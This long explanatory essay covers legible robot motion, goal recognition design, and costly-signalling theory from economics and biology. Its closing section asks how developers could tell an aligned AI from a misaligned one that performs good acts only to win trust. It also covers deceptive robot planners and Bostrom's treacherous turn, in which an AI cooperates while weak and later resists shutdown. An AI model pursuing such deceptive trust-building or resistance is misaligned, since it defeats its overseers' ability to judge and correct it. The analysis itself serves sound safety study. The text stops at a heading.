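A detour can be worthwhile if someone is waiting to act on what it reveals. Suppose the watcher on the map can start work once R is 75 per cent likely. The watcher can start after the agent has travelled about 9.0 units if the agent goes straight, but after 5.8 units if it goes through (4, 5). The detour makes the agent arrive 2.2 units later but lets the watcher start 3.2 units sooner. This is worthwhile if the watcher's work takes longer than the agent's, but not if the watcher would finish first anyway.

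*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 18 people who prepared tea orders alongside a two-armed robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. When two cups were close together, people recognised the robot's choice 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with direct motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference.

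Legible motion didn't reliably make the whole order quicker, though. Fifteen people finished sooner with it, but the average difference was small and could have been chance (p = 0.27). Some people recognised the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. The experiment also couldn't show how much time the detour would add, because the researchers made every reach last equally long by moving the robot faster on the longer path.

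The study also tested motion from a standard planner that avoids collisions but isn't designed to produce efficient or clear motion. The researchers chose the planner's least legible paths. People took far longer to recognise the cup with this motion than with the direct one, and the gap was larger than the one between direct and legible motion. An inefficient robot can therefore become much easier to read just by becoming more efficient, and it has to give up efficiency for clarity only after that.

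People who worked with the legible motion didn't seem to mind that it was indirect. Twelve of the 18 preferred it, and participants tended to rate it as matching their expectations at least as well as the direct motion did. Some described the direct motion as inefficient. Dragan and colleagues suggest that people come to think of a movement as the natural one when it makes the job easier.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both the loss of efficiency and the benefit when a robot makes its goal clear. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. This is useful for people with motor impairments, but they have to keep steering if they can't tell whether the robot has guessed correctly. Liu and colleagues made the robot's help legible, so that its movement showed which object it had guessed.

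They first tested this with 20 people, who saw two targets in almost the same direction on a screen. Halfway through each attempt, the program paused and people had to say which target the robot had inferred. They were right 54 per cent of the time with ordinary help, barely better than chance, compared with 96 per cent with a medium legibility setting and 99 per cent with a high one. Raising the setting from medium to high did not significantly reduce how hard people steered any further. Average ratings for collaboration were almost the same at the two settings, and some people found the high one too assertive. As on the map, most of the benefit came from the first part of the detour.

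Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible help, the average attempt took 11.13 seconds instead of 9.91, or 12 per cent longer. People's steering effort fell by 27 per cent, and their average rating of how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. For someone who finds steering tiring, that could be worth an extra second. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong, and they note that a person might find its mistake harder to ignore.

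In a second corridor study by Goyal and colleagues, with 45 people, legible robot motion still helped distracted participants walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot didn't consistently reflect this benefit.

Legible motion seems less helpful to people who supervise a robot and correct its mistakes. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each watch a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes. Participants could grab the arm and redirect it whenever they thought it was going wrong. Each group saw legible, direct or deliberately misleading motion, from a robot that was on course to succeed in either 25 or 75 per cent of the trials.

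The researchers found no significant evidence that legible motion helped people spot mistakes earlier or more accurately, although they had expected both. The robot's competence made more difference. People failed to correct 11 per cent of the incompetent robot's mistakes but only 3 per cent of the competent robot's. They also interrupted the competent robot more often when it was about to succeed. With only 10 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from legible motion. Another likely reason for the lack of a clear benefit is that people stepped in late. With legible or direct motion, the robot had on average only 4 to 16 per cent of its path left when they grabbed it, and by then even a direct path usually makes the goal fairly clear.

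Legible motion also had a drawback for robots that learn from corrections. Such robots often assume that a person who pushes harder is correcting them more precisely. Wang and colleagues found that this was true to some extent, but when the robot was incompetent, the link between force and precision was weaker with legible motion than with direct motion. They suggest that designers consider predictable motion instead if a robot often fails and they want people to correct it carefully.

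## Can the observer or the surroundings bear the cost instead of the agent?

A robot that bends its path to show its goal takes a longer route on every trip. Sometimes a change to the room can make the goal clear instead. Suppose an airport hall is a grid, with the entrance at (0, 0), the domestic gates at (−2, 4) and the international gates at (2, 4). Passengers move one square at a time, forwards, backwards or sideways, so the shortest route to either set of gates takes six steps. A passenger can take one of these routes by walking four steps straight ahead before turning, and until they turn, nobody can tell which gates they want.

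Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, used a hall like this to introduce the idea of changing a place so that agents in it reveal their goals sooner. Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the most steps an agent can take on a shortest path to one goal while still on a shortest path to another. In this hall, that number is four.

A barrier between (0, 0) and (0, 1) stops passengers from stepping straight ahead from the entrance, so they have to step left or right first. A step to the right lies on a shortest path to the international gates but not to the domestic ones, so the first step reveals the goal and worst-case distinctiveness falls to zero. The walk still takes six steps, and passengers lose only some choice of route, with 5 of the 15 shortest routes to the international gates remaining.

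Keren and colleagues never let a change lengthen the shortest path to any goal. Subject to that rule, they look for the lowest worst-case distinctiveness, and then for the fewest blocked moves. The rule covers only the goals the designer listed. A café at (0, 4), straight across the hall, would be four steps away without the barrier and six with it. If the designer had listed the café, the barrier would have broken the rule.

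The barrier adds no distance for passengers because the grid has many equally short routes. On the open map with goals L and R, there is only one shortest path to each goal, so any obstacle that changes it also lengthens it. An obstacle that forced the agent through (2, 5) would add the same 4 per cent as a voluntary detour. Worst-case distinctiveness is also a poor guide on that map. It is zero because the straight paths to L and R part at the start, yet an observer is only 55 per cent sure of the goal when the agent is halfway there. The measure suits an observer who notices the smallest deviation and knows that the agent always takes a shortest path.

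Keren and colleagues calculate the largest number of steps that shortest paths to two different goals can share, without listing every path. They use a program to plan for two imaginary agents that set out together, one for each goal. The program minimises the agents' total number of steps, minus a tiny amount for each step they share. That amount is too small to justify leaving a shortest path, so the best joint plan keeps the agents together for as long as their shortest paths allow, and the number of steps they share is the maximum.

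Free improvements were fairly uncommon. Keren and colleagues searched for them in 710 test problems, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found one in 47 per cent of the problems in one set of grids and 21 per cent in another, but in only 14 per cent of delivery problems and 9 per cent of block-stacking problems. Where they found one, it removed about three and a half ambiguous steps on average, but only one in the block-stacking problems. Some searches ran out of time, so the true shares may be higher.

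Real passengers also wander, and *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) allows them up to two more steps than they need. Worst-case distinctiveness in the hall then rises to six, and the single barrier makes no difference, because a passenger can step round it and rejoin the middle. Getting back to zero takes three barriers. A passenger who wanted to hide their goal could also use the two spare steps to start out towards the wrong gates. If there are no sensors beside the entrance, even an efficient passenger takes one step before the system can recognise the goal, and the airport has to pay for another sensor.

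### Choosing the clearer plan

A helpful passenger wouldn't need the barrier. Anyone going to the international gates can step right first and still arrive in six steps. If each step counts as one unit in the formula from the map, the international gates are 88 per cent likely after that first step, because someone going to the domestic gates would have wasted two steps. Walking up the middle would leave the probability at 50 per cent for four steps.

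Barriers work on agents that ignore the observer. Observer-aware planning instead has the agent consider the observer and look for choices like the early step to the right. *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) builds on the Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent's possible states, its actions and the chance of each result. The agent's reward normally depends on what happens in the world, but in this version it can also depend on what the observer believes.

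When the aim is legibility, the agent loses more reward the further the observer's probabilities are from certainty about the true goal. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) measures this gap as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities. If the observer gives each set of gates 50 per cent, the distance is 0.71. At 88 and 12 per cent it is 0.17, so the agent prefers to step right first. The paper extends the method to observers who see only part of what happens. With such observers, an agent may choose one path over another just because the observer can see it there.

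A planner can use the same calculation to hide a goal. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, generated plans that revealed the goal and plans that hid it, and found that the second kind were longer on average because they included time-wasting actions. Their later paper, *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019), deals with a friend and an adversary who watch at the same time but receive different observations. The planner picks actions that let the friend narrow the agent's goal to a few possibilities while leaving the adversary with many.

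When a clearer plan has to be longer, the extra length varies widely between kinds of problem. Persiani and Hellström took ten problems from each of nine standard sets, generated up to 200 plans for each problem and picked the plan that a simulated observer would find clearest, averaged over all its steps. In the ferry problems, the clearest plan scored 1.58 times as high for legibility as the most efficient plan and was 1.30 times as long. In block-stacking, it scored 2.44 times as high but was 6.24 times as long, and the planner could raise the score by repeating loops of actions. Dragan and Srinivasa had the same problem with paths that kept bending further out.

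A small penalty on length brought the block-stacking plans down to 2.54 times the shortest length, but the gain in legibility also shrank, to 1.24 times. In a set of computer-intrusion problems, the planner found no plan clearer than the most efficient one. These tests had no human participants.

### Training the observer

People could also learn how a robot moves, so the robot wouldn't have to change anything. If training led people to expect robots to take efficient enough routes, a robot on the map could make its goal fairly clear by going straight to it.

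Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), tried this with HERB, the two-armed robot from their earlier experiments. In an online study, 25 people watched 13 videos of HERB reaching for a bottle in different places on a table. Before and after this training, they considered six test situations. In each, they imagined how HERB would reach for the bottle, then watched three possible movements and picked the one that matched what they had imagined.

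Training raised the share of correct choices from 62 to 77 per cent. This was a useful gain, but people still chose wrongly nearly a quarter of the time, even though the researchers had made the task easy to learn. They were right only 84 per cent of the time even in situations from the training videos. Training didn't help when the bottle stood at the edge of the range, in places the videos hadn't covered.

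Seeing examples helped less when HERB moved oddly. For a second group, the researchers made HERB use its shoulder more and its wrist less, the opposite of how people reach. Accuracy rose from 34 per cent, about chance, to 48 per cent. When the options also included HERB's more natural movement, 48 per cent chose it, while 43 per cent chose the movement they had just been learning. Showing other groups 21 or 29 examples didn't improve accuracy, which was lower with 29 than with 13.

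The bottle was in plain view in these tests, so nobody had to guess the robot's goal. The tests show that people can learn to predict a robot's motion, up to a point, but not that they would then recognise its goal any sooner. The learning also took observers' time. The first group spent an average of 50 minutes on the videos and questions, and each new person who worked near the robot would need the same training.

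Training can also make people too comfortable. In a third experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they thought was safe, before and after watching the videos. Afterwards they stood about 19 centimetres closer on average, and half were now too close. The change in how many people stood too close fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it's a reason not to treat confidence in a robot as proof of understanding it.

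### Lights, text and speech

A robot can also announce what it is about to do. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared several kinds of announcement using the same four-legged robot. They made 78 short videos in which it met a pedestrian at a crossing, passed a pedestrian, turned or set off. Its underlying route stayed the same within each scenario, so the signals didn't require a detour. Each of 210 participants watched ten videos and predicted the robot's next action from six options, including "other".

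Without any signal, people were correct about 14 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Body movements such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way raised this to 44 per cent. Accuracy was 58 per cent with lights, 82 per cent with a recorded voice and 88 per cent with a text display. Adding another signal to a light, voice or text display didn't make people more accurate.

Text and speech had an advantage, since a display that read "TURNING LEFT" more or less gave participants the answer. The body movements weren't generated by a legibility planner, so the experiment can't show how a well-chosen path would compare with a lamp. Cohen and colleagues point out that online videos may make text and speech seem more effective than they would be on a real street, where there is noise, viewing angles are awkward and some people speak other languages.

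People were three times as accurate with body movement as with no signal but slightly less confident, averaging 4.2 rather than 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Confidence averaged above 5.5 with both voice and text. A person who has guessed correctly but isn't sure may still hesitate to act on the signal, as some of the people preparing tea with HERB did.

Words can also reveal a goal before anyone moves. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed 120 people animations of a human and a robot working together in a maze with locked doors. The human wanted one of four coloured gems. Half the participants also saw an instruction at the start, such as a request to unlock the blue door. Participants marked every gem that seemed likely at several points during each animation, and the researchers converted the answers into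 probabilities.

| Point in the animation | Probability of the true goal, actions only | Probability of the true goal, actions and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Middle | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| End | 0.92 | 0.94 |

People learned more from a one-sentence instruction at the start than from watching half an animation of purposeful movement. The instruction gave them about one bit of information, equivalent to ruling out two of the four gems. The actions then supplied most of the remaining information, and by the end the instruction made little difference.

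People seem to interpret an instruction much as they interpret a movement, by asking which goal would make it sensible. In one maze, the human could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem was nearer the red door. A request to unlock the blue door therefore suggested that the human wanted the yellow or blue gem, although the human had named neither.

In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) combined a signal with movement in a real room. Twelve people wearing a vibrating device repeatedly crossed the path of a wheeled robot. One long buzz meant the robot would go first, and three short ones meant the person should. The robot's planner slightly penalised each buzz, so it used one only when it was unclear who should go first.

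When the robot meant to give way, people walked in front of it more than 90 per cent of the time with the buzz, 72 per cent with communicative movement alone, and 33 per cent with a planner that only avoided collisions. When the robot did not mean to give way, people walked in front of it half the time with communicative movement alone and about 10 per cent of the time with the buzz. Movement alone was much better at showing that the robot would yield than at showing that it wouldn't.

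Those 12 people had learned beforehand what the buzzes meant, and the robot never sent a misleading one. Che and colleagues simulated a false signal, in which the robot announced that it would go first and then slowed down to let the person pass. Their model predicted that the person would believe the signal until the robot's movement contradicted it. Cohen and colleagues tested contradictory signals on people, such as text announcing a right turn while the robot's body turned left. Participants were less confident than when the signals agreed, but no less confident than when there was no signal.

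Lighting a lamp takes a robot about the same effort whichever way it is going, so an observer learns something from the lamp only if they have some reason to trust the robot. Suppose honest robots always light the lamp on the side they will turn towards, but the observer thinks a fifth of robots light the right-hand lamp whatever they intend. To the observer, a robot turning right is then five times as likely to light that lamp as one turning left, so seeing it lit raises their estimate of the probability of a right turn from 50 to 83 per cent. The estimate rises only to 67 per cent if they think half of robots light the right-hand lamp regardless, and stays at 50 if they think all robots do.

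## Does a signal have to be costly to be believed?

A robot's path can mislead people, just as a signal lamp can. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility planner assumes that the robot is trying to make its goal clear to its partner, but an agent that would gain from the observer's mistake could use the same formula to lower the observer's confidence in the true goal.

### Motion that suggests the wrong goal

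Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, built a planner that does this. It keeps the formula for the probability of each goal, but looks for the path that makes the true goal, G*, seem as unlikely as possible on average:

minimise ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) dt

With two goals, this is the same as making the wrong goal seem as likely as possible. The path bends towards the wrong goal and turns to the true one near the end.

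On the map with goals L and R, an agent bound for R could mislead the watcher by going through (−2, 5), where the watcher would be 68 per cent sure of L. That path is 11.22 units long, an efficiency loss of 12 per cent. An honest agent bound for R can make the watcher equally sure of R by going through (2, 5), with an efficiency loss of 4 per cent. Lying loses more efficiency here, but an agent with enough to gain would still lie.

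The researchers asked six people to draw misleading paths for a dot. About two thirds of the drawings exaggerated the movement towards a wrong goal, much as the planner does. Some of the other drawings switched back and forth between the goals or stayed ambiguous for as long as possible. When 313 people each watched part of a path that used one of these strategies, exaggeration caused the most wrong guesses and switching the fewest. Many people were unsure about the ambiguous path, but a surprising number were confident that the dot was "clearly" going to one side even though it was moving straight up the middle.

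The planner also worked for a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. In a test with 120 people, participants guessed the wrong bottle much more often when the arm followed the planner's path than when it reached directly. Some explained that the movement would have been inefficient if the robot had been reaching for the other bottle. The path misled them because they were sensibly applying the principle of rational action.

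Twelve people then played a game in which they had to grab the bottle that the robot was reaching for. The robot moved directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Seven people thought it had tricked them on purpose, while three thought its arm had to move that way. On average, people rated the robot as a better opponent afterwards but trusted it less.

The deception works less well with repetition. In a last experiment, 51 people guessed the dot's goal in six rounds and saw the true goal after each. A path that exaggerated towards the wrong goal fooled everyone in the first round, but far fewer people by the sixth. When there are only two goals, a robot that always points to the wrong one still reveals the right one.

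An observer deciding whether to trust a path therefore has to consider what the agent would gain and lose by lying, as well as which goal the path fits. Economists and biologists had been studying this problem for decades.

### Spence's job market

Job applicants know more about their abilities than the employer does, and all of them want to seem able. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed how education could help an employer tell them apart even if it taught them nothing useful for the job.

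In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y, in money and effort, and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required level, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Education beyond y* doesn't raise a worker's pay, and neither does any amount below it, so each worker gets either no education or exactly y*.

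If y* is the required level of education, a less productive worker keeps 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so education isn't worthwhile if y* is more than 1. A more productive worker keeps 2 − y*/2 with education, which is more than the 1 they would keep without it if y* is less than 2. Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore leads only the more productive workers to get educated. Economists call this a separating outcome, because people's choices reveal which kind of worker they are. In a pooling outcome, both kinds make the same choice, so it doesn't reveal which kind they are.

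| Required level | Cost to a more productive worker | What that worker keeps | What a less productive worker would keep by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.20, so copying pays |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.10 |

In a separating outcome, the less productive workers spend nothing on education and keep their full wage of 1. The more productive workers each spend between 0.5 and 1, depending on the level of education the employer has come to expect. Raising that level from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each of them another 0.40 but gives the employer no new information. With 50 workers of each kind, total output is 150, of which education uses up 27.5 at the lower level and 47.5 at the higher one.

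The signal can leave everyone worse off. If nobody could use education as a signal, the employer would pay each of the 100 workers the average, 1.5. With the signal, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. But if only 20 of the 100 were more productive, the average would be 1.2, and those 20 would be better off with a required education level of 1.1. Spence also notes that sorting workers can help put them in suitable jobs, a benefit the example leaves out.

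Workers can also pay for education that doesn't help the employer tell the two kinds apart. Suppose that the two kinds are equally common, and that the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with an education level of at least 0.4 and 1 to anyone with less. Both kinds then find it worthwhile to reach 0.4, so they end up with the same education. Education also can't separate the two kinds if it costs them the same, because they then face the same choice and make the same decision. It separates them in Spence's example because the same education costs the less productive workers more.

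### Peacocks and handicaps

A peahen choosing a mate has a problem like the employer's, since every peacock would benefit from seeming healthy. Zahavi (1975) suggested in *Mate Selection* that the peacock's tail is a test. Long, bright plumes make a male easier for predators to see and may make it harder for him to escape, so a male who has survived with them is probably of high quality. Zahavi called such a burden a handicap. An equally healthy male without the plumes would be more likely to survive, but females would have no way to pick him out.

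On this view, the display is informative because it is dangerous. Zahavi pointed out that warblers sing in the open, which seems needlessly risky if they only want to show where they are. A song that showed their location as safely and easily as possible would not be a sign of quality. Zahavi later extended this idea, which biologists call the handicap principle, to all honest signals.

*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) reports that three early attempts to model Zahavi's argument mathematically failed to support it. Many biologists changed their minds after *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) presented a model in which each male adjusts the strength of his display to his quality.

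In Grafen's worked example, a male with an initial chance of survival q chooses a level of advertising a, of at least 1, which reduces his chance of survival to q^a. At a = 3, an initial chance of 80 per cent falls to 51 per cent, and one of 40 per cent falls to 6 per cent. The same display harms the weaker male much more, since he keeps about a sixth of his original chance while the stronger male keeps nearly two thirds.

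Females use the display to form an estimate, p, of a male's original chance of survival. His overall success is p^r × q^a, where r is how strongly their estimate affects his number of mates. The model reaches equilibrium when no male could do better with a different display and no female could do better by judging displays differently. At equilibrium, stronger males advertise more, and females can work out each male's quality exactly.

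Advertising can greatly reduce a male's chance of survival. If r = 3 and the weakest male has a 20 per cent chance of surviving, a male who starts at 80 per cent advertises until his chance falls to about 21 per cent. If he survives, he gets 64 times as many mates as the weakest male.

Grafen concluded that when senders want receivers to overrate them, a stable signal of quality must be honest and costly, and must cost lower-quality senders more. This seemed to vindicate Zahavi.

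### Honest signals that cost nothing

An honest signal doesn't have to be costly. Hurd made this point in 1995, and Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, constructed a version of Grafen's own game in which signals are honest and have no cost, even though the two sides' interests conflict. The cost of cheating deters would-be cheats, and honest signallers don't incur it.

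In a hypothetical population, strong and weak animals can each display a badge of strength. If rivals believe the badge, they retreat, which is worth 3 to the animal displaying it.

| Cost of the badge to a strong animal | Cost of the badge to a weak animal | Net gain for the strong | Net gain for the weak | Who displays it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 | Only the strong |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | −1 | Only the strong |
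| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Both |

The badge stays just as reliable if the strong animal's cost falls from 1 to 0. If the weak animal's cost falls from 4 to 2 instead, every animal displays the badge, so rivals have no reason to retreat from it. The badge is then useless, even though it still costs strong animals 1.

In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues describe a species of paper wasp in which more broken-up facial spots seem to indicate a better fighter. The spots probably cost very little to grow, but other wasps are more aggressive towards poor fighters that have a good fighter's spots. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* presents a model in which sending an honest signal can itself even benefit the sender.

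A signal can also be honest if it costs everyone the same, as long as some senders gain more from the response. Suppose begging attracts predators and costs every chick in a nest 2. If a meal is worth 3 to a hungry chick and 1 to a full one, only the hungry chick should beg.

Penn and Számadó conclude that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. They argue that Grafen's model supports a different idea that Zahavi published in 1977, which closely resembles Spence's. In this version, males put as much into their displays as their condition makes worthwhile, and selection favours the display despite its cost, as with any other useful investment. Penn and Számadó recall Richard Dawkins's objection that if selection favoured handicaps for their own sake, it should produce males with one leg and one eye.

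Chisausky and colleagues defend a narrower version of the handicap hypothesis. One of them, Carl Bergstrom, had helped make the case in 2001 that honest signals can be cost-free. The group accepts this and no longer claims that all honest signals must be handicaps. But they argue that differences in cost can still keep signals honest when honest senders do bear a cost.

Whether honest signallers bear a cost depends on how quickly the cost of exaggerating rises. If it rises sharply as soon as an animal overstates its quality, honest signals can cost little. If it rises gradually, strong animals have to display more than weak ones would find worthwhile, which can be costly. Chisausky and colleagues see the difference between free signals and handicaps as one of degree.

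The two sides now agree that the cost of cheating matters more than the cost to an honest sender, and much of their remaining dispute is about the meaning of "handicap". Penn and Számadó complain that researchers have mostly measured how much honest signals cost, which can't show why they are honest. Lachmann and colleagues recommend instead measuring what it would cost an animal to depart from the honest signal. This is harder, because a working system may have few cheats to study.

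### What free messages can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, whether it is true or false. In their 1982 paper *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative to the extent that the sender and receiver want the same thing.

For example, suppose a robot knows how urgent its job is, on a scale from 0 to 100 with every level equally likely. It reports the urgency to a person, who then decides how long to wait. The person's ideal wait is one second for each point of urgency, and the robot's is always 10 seconds longer. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual wait and their ideal.

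The robot can't credibly give an exact number. If the person believed exact numbers, a robot at 50 would say 60 to get the extra 10 seconds. But it can credibly say whether the urgency is below or above 30. The person would wait 15 seconds after hearing "below" and 65 after hearing "above", because these are the averages of the two ranges. The ideal wait for a robot at exactly 30 is 40 seconds, which is 25 away from either, so both messages serve it equally well. Robots with less urgent jobs do better with the short wait and those with more urgent jobs do better with the long one, so none of them would gain by lying.

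The closer the robot's interests are to the person's, the more it can credibly say. If it wanted only 1 extra second, it could credibly distinguish up to seven levels of urgency. If it wanted 25 extra seconds or more, the person could learn nothing from a free message. If their interests didn't conflict, the robot could give the exact number.

In Dragan and colleagues' deception game, the person and the robot have completely opposed interests. The person scores 1 for inferring the robot's true goal and loses 1 for getting it wrong, and the robot's scores are the reverse. The robot's best strategy against a careful opponent is to lie at random half the time, so that its motion predicts its goal no better than a coin toss.

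Dragan and colleagues tested a robot that lied in the first round and then mixed lies with honest motion. Over six rounds, it caused more wrong guesses than a robot that always lied or one whose motion was always ambiguous. People saw it move honestly some of the time and kept trusting it, even though they had little reason to.

People's interests usually overlap only partly, but Lachmann and colleagues show that people don't need fully shared interests to communicate through language. When words take little effort to produce, one way to keep them honest is to punish liars, as the wasps do with false badges. Lying is then costly because of how others respond, and honest speakers don't bear that cost.

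### Two reasons to pay for a detour

Biologists divide the cost of a signal into two parts. Efficacy cost is the cost of getting the receiver to perceive and understand the signal. A bird in a noisy wood may have to sing loudly even if every listener trusts it. Strategic cost is the additional cost needed to stop dishonest senders from copying the signal.

Grafen also distinguishes "persuasive" signals, whose senders want to be overrated, from "informative" ones, whose senders want the receiver to judge correctly. Worker bees with the same mother and father, for example, have little reason to mislead each other about the temperature of the hive or the location of food. Grafen expects informative signals to be clear and cheap, with no waste.

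Penn and Számadó doubt that anyone can separate the two parts of the cost in practice. They argue that if females judge a male by how much he has invested in his tail, no part of that investment is merely the minimum needed to make a tail. The objection is persuasive for peacocks, but on the map we can compare an agent's cost with and without potential liars.

When a robot and a person are working together, the robot has no reason to pretend that it is going to the wrong goal. The detour through (2, 5) adds 0.43 units of travel, all of which is efficacy cost, since the robot only needs to be clear. With a more attentive partner, the robot could take the detour through (1, 5) instead, which adds only 0.05 units.

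Now suppose the watcher gives a reward worth 1 unit of travel to any agent that seems to be going to R. An agent bound for L could get the reward by passing through (2, 5), but it would have to travel 1.17 extra units, which is more than the reward is worth. An agent bound for R travels only 0.43 extra units, so it still gains. The detour separates the two agents for the same reason that education does in Spence's example.

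If the reward were worth 1.5, agents bound for L would copy the detour through (2, 5), and it would no longer reveal where anyone was going. Agents bound for R could set themselves apart by going through (3, 5) instead, which would cost them 1.17 units and a liar 2.18. That is about 0.7 units more for the honest agent than the detour that was clear enough for a partner, and this extra amount is strategic cost. It would still be necessary with a more attentive watcher, because the tiny detour through (1, 5) costs a liar only 0.43 units, so agents bound for L would copy it for either reward.

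A costly signal is no more trustworthy than a free one if a liar would bear the same cost as an honest sender and gain as much. For example, a robot could stop for ten seconds before every turn to show that its indicator lamp was truthful, but a deceptive robot could do the same.

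## What could a trustworthy AI do that an untrustworthy one would not copy?

In Spence's job market, education is a reliable signal if less productive workers would lose more by getting it than they would gain in pay. Developers deciding how much freedom to give an AI would like a signal that works the same way. Suppose their AI may be aligned, meaning that it has the goals they intended, or misaligned, meaning that it has other goals. Either kind would benefit from being trusted, because trust brings more freedom to pursue its goals. A signal separates the two if both of these conditions hold:

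cost to a misaligned AI > its chance of winning trust × the value of trust to it

cost to an aligned AI < its chance of winning trust × the value of trust to it

### How many good acts are enough?

Good conduct is the most obvious signal, but a misaligned AI may copy it. Suppose such an AI values later freedom of action at 100 and thinks good conduct has a 50 per cent chance of winning it. It loses 1 with each good act, because it spends the time on its developers' goals instead of its own. The expected gain is 50, so it will perform up to 50 good acts. If after 20 good acts the developers decide whether to grant the freedom, the AI has given up 20 for an expected 50, and those acts don't help the developers distinguish it from an aligned AI.

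The result changes if the misaligned AI is impatient or doubts that trust will come.

| Misaligned AI | Most good acts it would perform | Do 20 good acts separate it from an aligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | 50 | No |
| Values everything 5% less for each act it has to wait | 24 | No |
| Values everything 10% less for each act it has to wait | 17 | Yes |
| Sees only a 10% chance of winning trust | 10 | Yes |
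| Values later freedom at 1,000 | 500 | No |

The developers could ask for 51 good acts instead. An aligned AI would hardly mind, since good acts serve its own goals. But the developers don't know how much a misaligned AI would value its freedom, so they can't tell whether they need 51 acts or 501. They would also have to announce the number in advance, because an AI deciding whether to continue has no reason to consider the good acts it has already done. If it always believes that another 20 will give it a 50 per cent chance of freedom, it will keep finding them worthwhile, however many it has done.

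Signals that cost both kinds of AI the same are even less useful. Suppose trust is worth only 20 to an aligned AI, because it can do much of its work without being trusted. With the same 50 per cent chance, it would accept a cost of up to 10 to send a signal, while a misaligned AI would accept up to 50. Any shared cost high enough to deter the misaligned AI would also deter the aligned one. To separate them, the signal would have to cost the misaligned AI more than five times as much.

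Economists have long studied why people with bad motives behave well for a while. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little uncertainty about players' payoffs can make it worthwhile to build a reputation early in a game. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled people who become credible by being consistently reliable, and worked out when they would benefit from exploiting that reputation.

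One remedy is to raise the stakes gradually. In Watson's model in *Starting Small and Commitment*, partners who are unsure of each other generally begin with low stakes, and good and bad partners separate quickly. Suppose developers require 50 good acts before granting full freedom, but grant a little freedom after 10, which a misaligned AI could abuse for a gain of 15. Waiting for full freedom, worth an expected 50, would take another 40 good acts and leave a net gain of only 10, so the AI takes the 15 and reveals itself while it can do little harm. If the developers required only 20 good acts in total, waiting would bring a net gain of 40, and the AI would pass up the 15.

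### Good behaviour while weak

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a future in which cars and military drones cause less harm as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more capable AI in an isolated environment. It behaves better as they increase its intelligence, so they let it out. The AI, which cooperated while it was weak, starts to act on its own values once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The Alignment Forum page *Treacherous Turn* explains that a weak AI does better by trading with others and seeming friendly, but a strong one can take what it wants and resist being shut down.

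An AI's good behaviour while it is weak is still some evidence that it is aligned. Suppose half of all misaligned AIs would slip up within 20 acts because they were impatient, doubtful or careless. Twenty good acts would be twice as likely from an aligned AI as from a misaligned one, and would raise an observer's confidence that the AI is aligned from 50 to 67 per cent. If only one misaligned AI in ten would slip up, confidence would rise to 53 per cent. More capable AIs plan better and slip up less, so the same clean record is weaker evidence for them.

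Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn in which the AI isn't pretending at first. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and it gives helpful answers and earns money because it has no better way to do that. Later it becomes able to please the sponsor more by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The AI was sincerely pursuing its goal when it behaved well, so no test of whether it was hiding something would have revealed the problem.

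Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a similar difficulty in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Even a sincere promise may not reassure them, because leaders and their aims can change. In their model, a rival should hold back from attacking only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the loss from attacking divided by the loss from being betrayed. By the same rule, if an AI's developers would lose 1 unit by withholding trust and 100 by being betrayed, a 2 per cent chance that the AI's aims will change is too high for them to trust it, even if they are certain of its aims today.

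### What is an announcement worth?

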